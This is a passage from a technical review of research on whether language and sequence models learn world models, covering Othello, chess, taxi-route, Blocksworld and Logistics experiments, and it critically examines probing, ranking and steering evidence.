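A low probability also does not always mean that the model represents a move as illegal. Training on shortest paths would teach a model to avoid legal turns that lead away from the destination, just as the chess model in Toshniwal and colleagues' study avoided pointless moves. This may explain some of the low recall.

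Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the cut-off by looking only at the model's top choice. They call a model sound if that choice is legal after every valid sequence. They tested chess models by having a program play White and choose legal moves meant to provoke an illegal reply. None of their 24 models was sound. The strongest attack chose the move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. It succeeded in at least 97% of games against each of the 12 models trained on random games.

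A single illegal reply in a whole game was enough to count as a failure, so these models may still have been right about the vast majority of moves. But the result shows that the gap between predicting legal moves and having a correct world model does not depend on the choice of cut-off. Balogh and Jelasity also point out that full recovery may be too much to ask, because no method can be guaranteed to recover every finite automaton exactly from valid examples alone, though soundness is possible in theory.

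### The Othello model that passes

Next-token training can produce a coherent world model. Vafa and colleagues applied their measures to the two Othello models that Li and colleagues had trained. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. It kept playing legally in at least 96% of games even when the researchers replaced up to half of its moves. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and it completed only 5% of its games legally when the researchers replaced 10% of its moves at random.

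This answers the worry that no trained model could pass such strict tests. It also weakens Vafa and colleagues' claim that the older tests had shown the two models performing similarly. Li and colleagues had reported illegal moves in 0.01% of positions for one model and 5.17% for the other. The success rates look similar, but the second error rate is about 500 times the first, so the legal-move test had already separated the models.

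Yuan and Søgaard (2025) read the Othello evidence more favourably. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven learn the layout of the board.

The taxi results also improve with more training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. Their ordinary transformer scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of routes when random turns replaced 75% of its own. A version that also learned to predict its own next internal state scored 0.71 on compression and completed 95% of these detour routes. A third version, trained to predict several tokens ahead, scored 0.32 on compression but completed 87% of the detour routes, so a low compression score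 does not always mean poor recovery from detours. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) instead reports that predicting several tokens ahead raises compression precision, so its effect on compression may depend on the details of the method.

### Different boards, same legal moves

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by three of the same researchers, returns to the question by testing what models learn from a few new examples. The researchers gave sequence models trained on Othello small new tasks in which every board has a random label, 0 or 1. After training on 100 labelled examples, a model that relies on the board should give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same board, and unrelated answers for different boards. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), the transformer scored 0.70 for treating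 identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, although its top move was legal 99.9% of the time.

The model was more likely to confuse different boards when they had the same legal moves. The second score was 0.46 for those pairs, compared with 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. All five kinds of network in the study showed this tendency. When the researchers trained models to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the true one. The models had apparently kept enough information about the board to find the next move, but represented the rest less accurately.

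These scores call for some caution, because a transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same two measures. The trained model was still much better at learning real properties of the board, with 96% accuracy at predicting which player has more discs, compared with 75% for the untrained one. It must therefore have had useful information about the board that the random labels did not reveal.

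### A faithful map in the same model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reply most directly to the taxi experiment in *World Modeling in Transformers*, which examines the activations of the random-walk model itself. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and could also recover the streets. Given the model's state at an intersection and a legal turn, a linear probe predicted the correct next intersection 89% of the time, even for intersections it had not been trained on.

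The model also uses this map. Beckmann and colleagues altered its activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection next to its destination. For 94% of intersections, the model then chose the correct turn from the new position in more than half of the attempts.

They trace the bad routes to errors about the taxi's position. The model packs more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activation space, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the current position is weak, the representation of another intersection can override it, and the model predicts a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's. This happens most often when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. These conditions hold in 0.1% of states on ordinary routes but 5.4% on routes like those behind the spaghetti-like map.

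Beckmann and colleagues also interpret compression failures differently from Vafa and colleagues, who took them as a sign that the model does not recognise when two histories lead to the same state. In all 146 pairs of histories that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including 94 that failed the test, the activations showed the correct shared intersection after both histories. The errors came later, on the long continuations. When they kept the histories fixed and moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

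Errors about position may not fully explain the failures. When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct position to the activations after every move, the share of routes with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. But compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, and success with adversarial detours only from 63% to 72%. Either the correction was imperfect or something else also goes wrong on difficult routes.

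The random-walk model therefore has a world model in the representational sense, although its behaviour departs from the true map on long and unusual routes. We cannot conclude that the model trained on shortest paths has one too, because Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in its activations. Vafa and colleagues' probe had identified the right intersection 91% of the time, but the two groups used different decoders, and Beckmann and colleagues' simpler one may miss the form in which the model represents position. The model names legal turns almost perfectly, but its performance on detours suggests that it lacks a usable map.

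As in Othello, Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, and that during training the model learned which turns were legal before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. They see this as an advantage because mistaking one intersection for another with the same legal turns does no immediate harm. However, a legal-move test can't detect that mistake. The 4,516 intersections they studied fall into only 104 groups by legal turns, so knowing the legal turns at one moment leaves an average of 43 possible positions.

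### Same actions now, different states later

Unlike the taxi task, planning questions usually list the facts that are true now, so the model does not have to infer them from a history. But a correct answer about which actions are applicable still shows little about how well the model tracks later states.

The two four-block towers allow the same first action and differ two steps later. The same states are reachable from both, because every move in Blocksworld can be undone. In Sokoban, two states can allow the same first moves but differ in what is reachable. Suppose the player stands in an open room, several squares from the only box, and the goal square is in the middle of the room. In one state, the box is far enough from the wall for the player to get behind it and push. In another, it is against the wall. The player has the same four moves in both states, but the box can reach the goal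 only in the first.

A model that grouped states by their legal actions would answer every applicability question about these two states correctly. But it would give the same answer to both reachability questions, and one answer would be wrong. A benchmark could test for this error by pairing states that have the same applicable actions but different reachable facts. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) takes a more direct approach for chess, training models to output the complete game state after every move.

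The detour results also suggest a harder test of long plans than the one Corrêa and colleagues gave frontier models. In their test, each model chose all of its own actions, as the taxi models did on the routes where they performed very well. The harder test would replace some of the actions in a plan with other legal ones, use a planner to check that the goal is still reachable, and ask the model to continue from there.

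## A fine-tuned planner that separates valid from invalid actions internally but not in its outputs

In the Manhattan experiment, the model trained on random walks learned the street map far better than the models trained on shortest paths. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) made a similar comparison with a pretrained language model and two planning domains in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, on example plans and tested whether it could tell valid actions from invalid ones ("valid" is their word for applicable). The model's activations separated the two kinds of action, but the probabilities it gave to each action did not.

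### Three sources of plans

One domain was Blocksworld with three to five blocks. The other was a simplified version of Logistics in which a single aeroplane carries three or four packages, without any trucks. Each training example gave a goal, an initial state and a sequence of actions. None of the examples contained an invalid action. The plans came from three sources:

- **Random walks.** A program takes two to five valid actions at random and declares the state where it ends up to be the goal.
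- **Random walks without cycles.** The program does the same but never returns to a state it has already visited on that walk.
- **Optimal plans.** The planner Fast Downward solves randomly generated problems. Emami and colleagues call these plans optimal, though some may only be close to it.

Cycles are common in ordinary random walks because the program can undo its previous action. When Emami and colleagues generated walks of up to 11 steps, the number of different states was 80% of the walk's length in the median walk and 40% in the worst.

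The three training sets for each domain were the same size, with about 22,000 plans each for Blocksworld and 16,000 for Logistics. Emami and colleagues also trained versions that wrote out the state after every action. The models that wrote only actions reached the goal in 99% of held-out problems on average, whichever plans they had trained on, so testing only their planning would have shown almost no difference between them.

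### Stopping a plan midway

The test of validity has five steps:

1. The model reads a goal and an initial state and writes a complete plan. Emami and colleagues discard the plan if it contains an invalid action.
2. They cut the plan at a random point and keep the actions before the cut.
3. A program lists every possible next action and marks it as valid or invalid in the state at that point.
4. They append each of these actions in turn to the shortened plan and feed the text back to the model.
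5. At the tokens of the appended action, they record the activations in every layer and the probabilities the model gives to those tokens.

For example, in the three-block problem where A is on B and the goal is "C on A", the cut might come after "pick up C". The program then appends each of the 24 actions in turn, of which only "put down C" and "stack C on A" are valid.

Emami and colleagues tested the activations by averaging them over each action's tokens and training a linear probe for each layer to predict whether the action was valid. They tested the outputs by ranking the actions by the average log probability of the same tokens. A plan passed only if every valid action ranked above every invalid one.

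They could not score the probes by accuracy, because often more than 90% of the actions were invalid. With three blocks, the 22 reachable states and 24 actions make 528 combinations, of which 42 are valid. A probe that called every action invalid would be 92% accurate. Emami and colleagues therefore used the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of actions the probe labels valid that are actually valid, and recall is the share of valid actions that it labels valid. The probe that labels everything invalid has an F1 of 0. On the three-block world, even a probe that classified 97% of valid actions and 97% of invalid ones correctly would have an F1 of only 0.84.

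### Near-perfect probes and poor rankings

The validity probes reached an F1 of about 1.0 from the middle layers upwards, regardless of which plans the model had trained on or whether it wrote out states. The activations must contain information about how the action fits the current state, because a probe could not score this high by learning which action names are usually valid. In the three-block world, no action is valid in more than three of the 22 states, so a probe that used only action names could reach an F1 of at most 0.21 if all states were equally common.

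The rankings were much worse for most of the models. In the table, "ranking" is the percentage of plans in which all valid actions ranked above all invalid ones.

| Training plans | Blocksworld: goal reached, % | Blocksworld: ranking, % | Logistics: goal reached, % | Logistics: ranking, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97 | 80 | 100 | 82 |
| Random walks without cycles | 99 | 36 | 100 | 33 |
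| Optimal plans | 100 | 9 | 99 | 4 |
| Random walks, states written out | 75 | 83 | 5 | 79 |
| Random walks without cycles, states written out | 98 | 20 | 2 | 27 |
| Optimal plans, states written out | 92 | 19 | 98 | 4 |

Writing out the states barely improved the rankings and made some models much worse at planning, especially the Logistics models trained on either kind of random walk. The states make the training sequences much longer, and Emami and colleagues found that training these models on more plans raised their average success rate to 97%.

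### Why a valid action can be improbable

In the three-block problem, "pick up C" and "unstack A from B" are both valid at the start, but an optimal plan always picks up C. The training loss for that step is −ln P(pick up C), which is lowest when the model gives "pick up C" a probability of 1. Training therefore lowers the probability of "unstack A from B" just as it does for an impossible action such as "pick up B", because the loss does not depend on whether the other actions are valid. Balogh and Jelasity describe the same problem in chess, where next-token training on good games does not let a model distinguish illegal moves from bad ones.

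The models trained on optimal plans behaved as expected under this account. They gave almost all the probability to the action they chose and very little to any other action, valid or not. Some of their few passes may have been automatic. When all the blocks form one tower and the hand is empty, only one action is valid. The model must have chosen that action, because Emami and colleagues discarded plans with invalid actions, and the action it chooses ranks first.

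Random walks contain many valid but pointless actions, so the model learns to give them some probability. Removing cycles from the walks removes a whole class of these actions. For example, "put down C" is always valid after "pick up C", but it never follows it in a walk without cycles because it leads back to the previous state. A model that learned the cycle-free walks perfectly would give "put down C" zero probability at that point, the same as an invalid action. Emami and colleagues also suspect that this explains the drop in the ranking score from about 80% to about 35%.

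This complicates their conclusion that training data that covers more states leads to a better world model. The walks without cycles cover more states for their length than ordinary walks, but led to much worse rankings. The ranking score seems to depend on how many of each state's valid actions appear in the training data, rather than on how many states appear.

As with the taxi routes, a low probability therefore does not prove that the model treats an action as impossible. Linguists face the same problem because a grammatical sentence can also be unlikely. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, found that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly unless the sentences come in closely matched pairs.

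Activations can separate valid from invalid better than outputs do. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would learn the wrong rule. This lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points across 25 models.

The matched pairs suggest a fairer test for planning. Emami and colleagues compared different actions in the same state, so an action's rank also reflects how useful it is. One could instead compare the same action in two similar states with the same goal, one where the action is valid and one where it is not.

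Another remedy is to include invalid actions in the training data and label them. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained small transformers on sequences of actions from random walks. The sequences contained no states, but labels showed which actions were applicable. They extracted preconditions and effects in STRIPS form from the trained networks, and ordinary planners could use these to solve new problems. One network was a nearly standard transformer, with attention modified to favour the most recent relevant action. Gemma, by contrast, had to infer what was allowed from examples of valid actions alone.

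### "Hand empty" but not "A on B"

Emami and colleagues also trained a probe for each fact about the state, to predict whether it would be true after the appended action. They report results for the models trained on ordinary random walks without written states. In Blocksworld, the probes predicted perfectly whether the hand was empty and did well on most other kinds of fact, but they did badly at predicting which block was on which. In Logistics, the location of a package was the hardest fact to decode.

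With five blocks there are 36 facts, and 20 of them have the form "block X is on block Y". The probes therefore did worst on the facts about how the blocks are stacked. Emami and colleagues see this as a sign that the models recovered only part of the world model.

Some of the difference may come from the F1 score, which is lower for rare facts even when the probe is equally accurate. In the five-block world, the hand is empty in 58% of the 866 reachable states, while A is on B in only 13%. A probe that was right 90% of the time, both when the fact is true and when it is false, would score 0.91 for "hand empty" and 0.70 for "A on B". Emami and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance may explain the pattern.

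The near-perfect validity scores also show that the network has some information about the stacks. "Unstack A from B" is valid only if A is on B, so a network that can distinguish valid from invalid uses of this action must be able to determine whether A is on B, at least when the action comes up.

Gemma could separate valid from invalid actions without keeping a list of all true facts. Núñez-Molina and colleagues built a transformer that finds, for each precondition of an action, the most recent earlier action that changed it. The precondition holds if that action made it true. If no earlier action changed it, the network treats it as met, because the method ignores the initial state. They proved that a single layer can do this exactly, with one attention head per fact. Gemma would also have to check the initial state in its prompt. It is unknown whether Gemma uses a similar method, but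 that would explain why validity is easier to decode than the state.

The arrangement of blocks deep inside a tower does not affect which actions are valid next. The two four-block towers from the taxi discussion both have D on C and differ only in the order of A and B below them. A validity probe could therefore be right about every action in both states even if the activations did not encode that order.

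Training may also favour information that the task requires. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, had language models plan how to move objects between containers. They distinguish information sufficient to predict what any action will do from information sufficient only to choose good actions, such as which object to move next. Fine-tuning raised the share of problems in which Llama 2 13B reached the goal from 3% to 88% on one data set. Probes showed that the fine-tuned models tended to keep information needed to choose good actions rather than a general description of the world.

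Li and colleagues also point out that most of an Othello board can be worked out from the set of legal moves, so a probe that finds the board may only show that the model has the information it needs to predict those moves.

### Six to ten blocks

A model that has learned the rules of Blocksworld should be able to apply them to more blocks than it saw in training. Emami and colleagues tested the models that wrote only actions on 261 PlanBench problems with six to ten blocks. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of plans that reached the goal and the second is the percentage that contained no invalid action.

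| Training plans | 6 blocks | 7 blocks | 8 blocks | 9 blocks | 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 0 / 72 | 0 / 60 | 0 / 55 | 0 / 51 | 0 / 58 |
| Random walks without cycles | 53 / 53 | 28 / 30 | 6 / 14 | 2 / 16 | 0 / 4 |
| Optimal plans | 59 / 64 | 31 / 40 | 14 / 23 | 6 / 16 | 6 / 10 |

The models with the best rankings on familiar problems reached none of the goals here, but more than half of their plans were valid from start to finish, a higher share than for either other group. The most likely explanation is that they still followed the rules but had never learned to work towards a distant goal, since their training walks had at most five steps. Their plans may also have been short, which would make them easier to keep valid.

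Because the probabilities of valid actions fell sharply on the larger problems, Emami and colleagues instead conclude that these models lost the ability to separate valid from invalid actions by probability. However, the distributions they compare include only valid actions. If the probabilities of invalid actions fell just as far, valid actions could still have ranked above invalid ones.

The validity probes also worked well on the larger problems for all three groups. This is the best evidence in the study that the activations contain something more general than patterns from the training problems. But Emami and colleagues analysed only entirely valid plans, which the models trained on walks without cycles produced only 4% of the time at ten blocks. The probe scores therefore do not show what the activations contained when a model was about to make an invalid move.

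Adding blocks is also a smaller change than switching to a new domain. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model solved about 80% of problems in the domains it had trained on, but that its performance collapsed in other domains.

### What the probe scores leave open

Emami and colleagues do not report how well the same probes work on Gemma before fine-tuning. Gemma had probably already read many Blocksworld plans, and the validity scores were nearly the same after all three kinds of training. The fine-tuning may therefore have taught the model to write plans without much improving its ability to recognise valid actions.

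They also split the probe data into training and test sets at random, so two actions appended to the same shortened plan could end up in different sets. The probe may therefore have been tested on states that were also in its training data. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a study of agents that choose actions after reasoning, avoids this by keeping all the data from one trajectory in the same set.

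*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a further check, the control task. A researcher trains a second probe on random labels and subtracts its score from that of the real probe. If the difference is small, the real probe may have succeeded because it can learn almost anything from the activations. If each action name had one fixed random label, however, a probe could memorize the label for each name. It would be better to shuffle the real labels among the actions appended to the same plan, which keeps the number of valid actions in each state the same.

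*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predict whether a model will recover the right answer from an intermediate state, and the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position in the text. All 50 probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Emami and colleagues report no control tasks, although the limit of 0.21 for action names rules out the simplest shortcut.

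The comparison between probes and probabilities is also uneven. The probes learned from labelled examples of valid and invalid actions, while the ranking used the model's probabilities without adjustment. The model also predicts the "B" in "pick up B" before it has read that token, whereas the probe's input includes the activations at "B" and at the closing bracket, where the whole action is known.

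The model's activations might therefore distinguish an invalid action from a valid one only after the model has read it, which would be too late to stop the model from writing it. A better comparison would use a probe trained on the activations just before the action to predict which actions are valid at that point.

### From decodable to used

Emami and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the model uses the information their probes found. For example, they could have altered the activations for "hand empty" to see whether picking up a block became less likely. A similar intervention in the taxi model trained on random walks changed the model's turns.

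A probe that decodes well may still point to the wrong place in the activations for such a test. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that fit a weighted sum of activations to a number. If the activations are expressed in uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is

w = cov / (var + λ/n)

Here cov is the direction's covariance with the target, var is its variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose the first direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and the second has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001, perhaps by chance. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe gives the larger weight to a direction that hardly varies. With λ/n at 0.1, the weights become about 0.45 and 0.01.

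Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with people's years of birth. They replaced the part of one person's activation along the probe's direction with the same part of another person's, then checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. The probe without a penalty decoded the year best, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.25 for the best penalised probe. But swapping along its direction left the error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as making no change, while swapping along the penalised probe's direction reduced it to 7.1. Emami and colleagues used a different kind of regression, so the formula does not apply exactly, but high probe scores alone would not reveal such a problem in their work either.

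Removing a probe's direction from a model's activations is a common way to test whether the model needs the information the probe detects. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) applied this test to a small network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Probes detected with about 90% accuracy whether a Sudoku rule was broken or a path was valid, but removing their directions hurt performance no more than removing random ones.

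The network may still have used the information despite this result. Jiang (2026) found in *Refit the Probe* that a new probe trained after the removal could usually decode the same information just as well. In one network that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, probe accuracy was 100% before and after the removal. The activations can contain the same information in several places, so removing one copy leaves the others.

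Jiang therefore removed one direction after another until no linear probe could do better than chance. Two pretrained models then lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task, while removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%. The models had relied heavily on representations that had seemed irrelevant. Someone who removed only the single validity direction from Gemma and saw no effect could likewise wrongly conclude that its representation of validity was irrelevant.

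The chess models of Balogh and Jelasity are the closest parallel to Gemma's split between activations and outputs. In one attack, the opponent chose moves to make a probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible, and the models sometimes replied with an illegal move. For models trained on the largest data sets, between 81% and 98% of these illegal moves were also illegal on the board that the probe read from the activations. In those cases, the activations contained enough information to rule out the move, but the model still made it. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards found by the probes play no causal role in most of their models.

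Their results also show that training on good games can hide a model's poor grasp of the rules. A model trained on 16 million human games resisted the strongest attack in about 60% of games that began with familiar openings, but in only 14% of games that began with 60 random legal moves.

Other models do use the information that probes find in their activations. In *MetaOthello* (2026), adding a probe's weights to the activations changed the model's predictions to fit a different board. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shifting activations along decoded spatial directions changed the model's answer about an object's location. The answer matched the new position in 74% of cases overall, and in all 100 cases where the new position was "above".

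However, success in one setting does not carry over to others. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a readout of the activations predicted fairly well how settled an agent was on its next action. But shifting the activations towards a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same as shifting them in a random direction. Replacing the activations for 12 whole tokens with those from another run produced the intended action in 20.8% of cases.

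Replacing whole activations is a weaker test of what the model uses, because it transfers all the information in them at once. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that the activation just before a word has to contain whatever the network needs to produce that word. If someone replaced Gemma's activations just before "pick up C" with those from just before "put down C", the model might well write "put down C", but that would not show whether its output depended on the hand holding C.

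## How reasoning models represent a renamed world while they think

Emami and colleagues tested a model already trained on thousands of plans for its domain. By contrast, a reasoning model given Blocksworld with unfamiliar names has to work out what each action does from the rules in the prompt. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model's activations change while it does this, mostly in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from the Qwen team.

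### Fifteen sets of names

In Mystery Blocksworld, "attack" means picking up a block, "succumb" putting it down, "overcome" stacking it and "feast" unstacking it. The prompt lists every action's preconditions and effects. Suppose the goal is "A craves C". Only "overcome" makes a "craves" fact true, and it requires "pain A" and "province C". "Attack A" makes "pain A" true if "province A", "planet A" and "harmony" are true. A model can plan this way without connecting "craves" to "is on top of".

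Kharlapenko and colleagues added 14 more sets of names and used 300 four-block puzzles. QwQ solved 96% of the puzzles with ordinary names but only about a third with the names above, and the average length of its reasoning grew from 3,633 tokens to 16,186. The score of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 92% to 18%. The table shows QwQ's results for some of the 15 sets and for four of the five sets that the researchers added later.

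| Pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Solved, % |
|---|---|
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65 |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48 |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33 |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29 |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27 |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14 |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7 |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5 |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5 |

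Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that names with a coherent meaning of their own make it harder for the model to see the underlying structure. The lowest scores fit this conclusion, since they came from names that reverse the true meanings, such as "release" for picking up and "grasp" for putting down. But the model did about as well with the cooking words as with the nonsense words, and it did better with "whisper" and "banish" than with either, so coherence cannot be the whole explanation.

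QwQ recognised Blocksworld behind the random strings in the first row and translated the names back, which took only about 2,000 tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore left this set out when they analysed the activations.

They also read traces from QwQ and DeepSeek models and found that the reasoning usually goes through the same phases. The model first compares the initial state with the goal to find the facts that differ. It then alternates between searching backwards from the goal, as in the "craves" example, and exploring, which means trying actions to see what states they lead to. This takes up about the first half of the trace. In the second half, the model builds a plan, checks it, rebuilds it when something conflicts, and verifies the result once more before answering. The exploration is progression carried out in writing, and it lets the model discover which states are reachable.

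### The same action under different names

To follow one action through the reasoning, Kharlapenko and colleagues stopped at every 200th token and looked back over the last 100. They found each mention of the action's name and averaged the activations of one layer over all the mentions in a batch of traces. They took this method from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, who had studied how words take on new meanings within a prompt. The result is a vector r_a for each action a at each point in the reasoning. The researchers then subtracted the mean of the four actions:

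r̃_a = r_a − (r_pick up + r_put down + r_stack + r_unstack) / 4

This removes what the four have in common and leaves what distinguishes each one. They compared these vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

"Attack" means picking up in one version, and "illuminate" means picking up in another. If the model works out what the names stand for, its vectors for the two words should become more similar. The similarity between matching actions did rise during the reasoning, and it levelled off at about 7,000 tokens, typically when QwQ stopped examining single actions and began to chain them together. At that point, the vectors in the deeper layers were grouped by action, regardless of name.

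Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. Kharlapenko and colleagues also averaged each action's vectors over all the namings and compared the individual vectors with these averages. They stress that the similarity to the averages of the other actions became increasingly negative. But after the subtraction, the four averages add up to zero, so if they are about equally long, a similarity of 0.6 with the matching average forces a mean similarity of −0.2 with the other three. The matching average also includes the vector being compared with it. At 7,000 tokens, that alone would give a similarity of about 0.27 (1/√14) if the 14 namings had nothing in common.

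Rising similarity may also have little to do with learning the rules. In ordinary Blocksworld, which QwQ knows well, similarity to the renamed versions also started near zero and rose as the model reasoned. Kharlapenko and colleagues take this to mean that the model builds abstract representations even when the names are familiar. So low similarity early in a trace does not show that the model does not yet understand the actions.

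### Reading the reasoning is enough

The researchers then gave QwQ's traces to its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which had solved none of the renamed puzzles. The base model's vectors converged only slightly more slowly than QwQ's. So a language model's vectors change this way when it reads a long text that uses the words consistently, even if it hasn't been trained to reason. Reasoning models write such texts themselves.

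Convergence does not guarantee success either. The vectors of a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 also converged and levelled off at about 7,000 tokens, but the model solved only 8% of the puzzles with the "attack" names.

Research on simpler tasks suggests how a model can come to represent a renamed world. Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words on a 4 × 4 grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a long random walk from word to neighbouring word. The model's averaged activations for the words came to form the same grid, and the model learned to name valid next words. Park and colleagues inferred that this reorganisation enabled the model to do the task.

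A later blog post, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, gives a simpler explanation. Some attention heads copy information from the previous token, which mixes each word's activations with those of a neighbour on the grid. Mixing random vectors with their neighbours once is enough to make the grid appear. Other heads, called induction heads, retrieve what followed a word earlier in the text. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads left the grid visible but reduced the model's accuracy on the task from about 90% to 40%.

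Shared context could account for some of the convergence in the Blocksworld result. Mixing cannot explain it so simply, because the neighbouring action names differ between versions, but the text around an action is otherwise similar in every version. For instance, unstacking always involves two blocks and the word "from".

### Changing the representations

Like a high probe score, rising similarity does not show that the model uses what its activations encode. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models a random walk on a grid of words, followed by examples of a rule, such as "go two steps down", and asked them to apply the rule to another word. The activations encoded the grid, but even on a 4 × 4 grid the models were right only about 40% of the time. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt simply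 listed the coordinates. Lepori and colleagues call such unused representations inert and say they do not amount to a world model.

The prompt can also affect whether a model uses a representation it already has. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put solved examples from other grids before the same kind of question. Accuracy rose, although a probe could read the grid equally well with and without the examples. Removing the grid information from the activations also did more damage, relative to removing random directions, when the examples were present.

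Kharlapenko and colleagues tested QwQ in a similar way, by steering. They collected vectors from late in successful traces, at 7,000 tokens, and added them early in the reasoning on 100 other puzzles. Between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, wherever an action or fact name appeared, they replaced its activation h with

h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v

and rescaled h′ to the length of h. The vector v came either from the same naming or from the average over all namings. The model then continued from there. The table shows the mean change in the share of puzzles solved, in percentage points, over 14 namings.

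| Layer | Vectors from the same naming | Vectors averaged over namings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| 30 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| 40 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| 50 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

The largest gain is less than two extra puzzles in a hundred. Three of the eight results (both results at layer 20 and the averaged vectors at layer 40) are significant at the 5% level in one-sided tests, but none would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests. Random vectors at layer 20 lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, with an uncertainty of about one point either way, so it isn't clear that random and meaningful vectors differ in their effect.

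Kharlapenko and colleagues also report gains of up to about ten points for individual namings. For these figures, they chose the best of four layers for each naming, which raises the average gain to about four points, more than twice the average gain from any single layer.

Two of the controls make the gains harder to interpret. In the first ten layers, even random vectors improved accuracy, perhaps because they disrupted the misleading meanings of the words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers shuffled the vectors, so that "pick up" might receive the vector for "stack". This hurt performance in the middle layers, as expected if the vectors carry the meaning of each action. But from layer 30 on, the shuffled vectors helped about as much as the correct ones.

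The best evidence comes from subtracting the vectors. When Kharlapenko and colleagues did this between tokens 2,000 and 4,000, accuracy was 2.9 points lower (standard error 1.1) than when they subtracted shuffled vectors. Both subtractions disturb the model to a similar degree, so the difference should come from matching each vector to its own action.

In another experiment, they completely replaced the names' activations with vectors that were the same for every naming. The model did better when each action received its own vector than when the vectors were shuffled. But it stayed reasonably accurate even when all the actions received the same vector, so it must have told them apart by other means, such as the text outside the altered stretch.

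These interventions provide causal evidence, which a probe can't, that QwQ's success depends to a small extent on how it represents the actions. They don't show which rules the vectors contain. In the taxi model, changing the represented position led to a predictable turn. A similar test here would give "attack" the vector for "overcome" and check whether QwQ then treats "pain" as a precondition of "attack". Kharlapenko and colleagues also didn't decode the current state of the blocks, so their results concern the meaning of actions and not the tracking of states.

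### A written state that goes wrong

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, studied state tracking in agents that keep their record of the world in text. At every step, one call to a language model reads the record and chooses an action, and another updates the record based on the observed result. A third call checks the action but cannot change it. A simulator holds the true state, so a program can score how well the record matches it. The "world model" in the title is this written record, and the study did not examine activations.

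The agents worked in three simulated worlds. In one, they moved objects between rooms and containers. In another, they got through doors with keys and switches, and in the third, they called software tools that need the output of earlier tools. Song and Cai varied the number of things to track (5, 10, 20 or 40) and the number of preconditions that tie the steps together. They ran each combination 100 times, with a limit of 40 steps.

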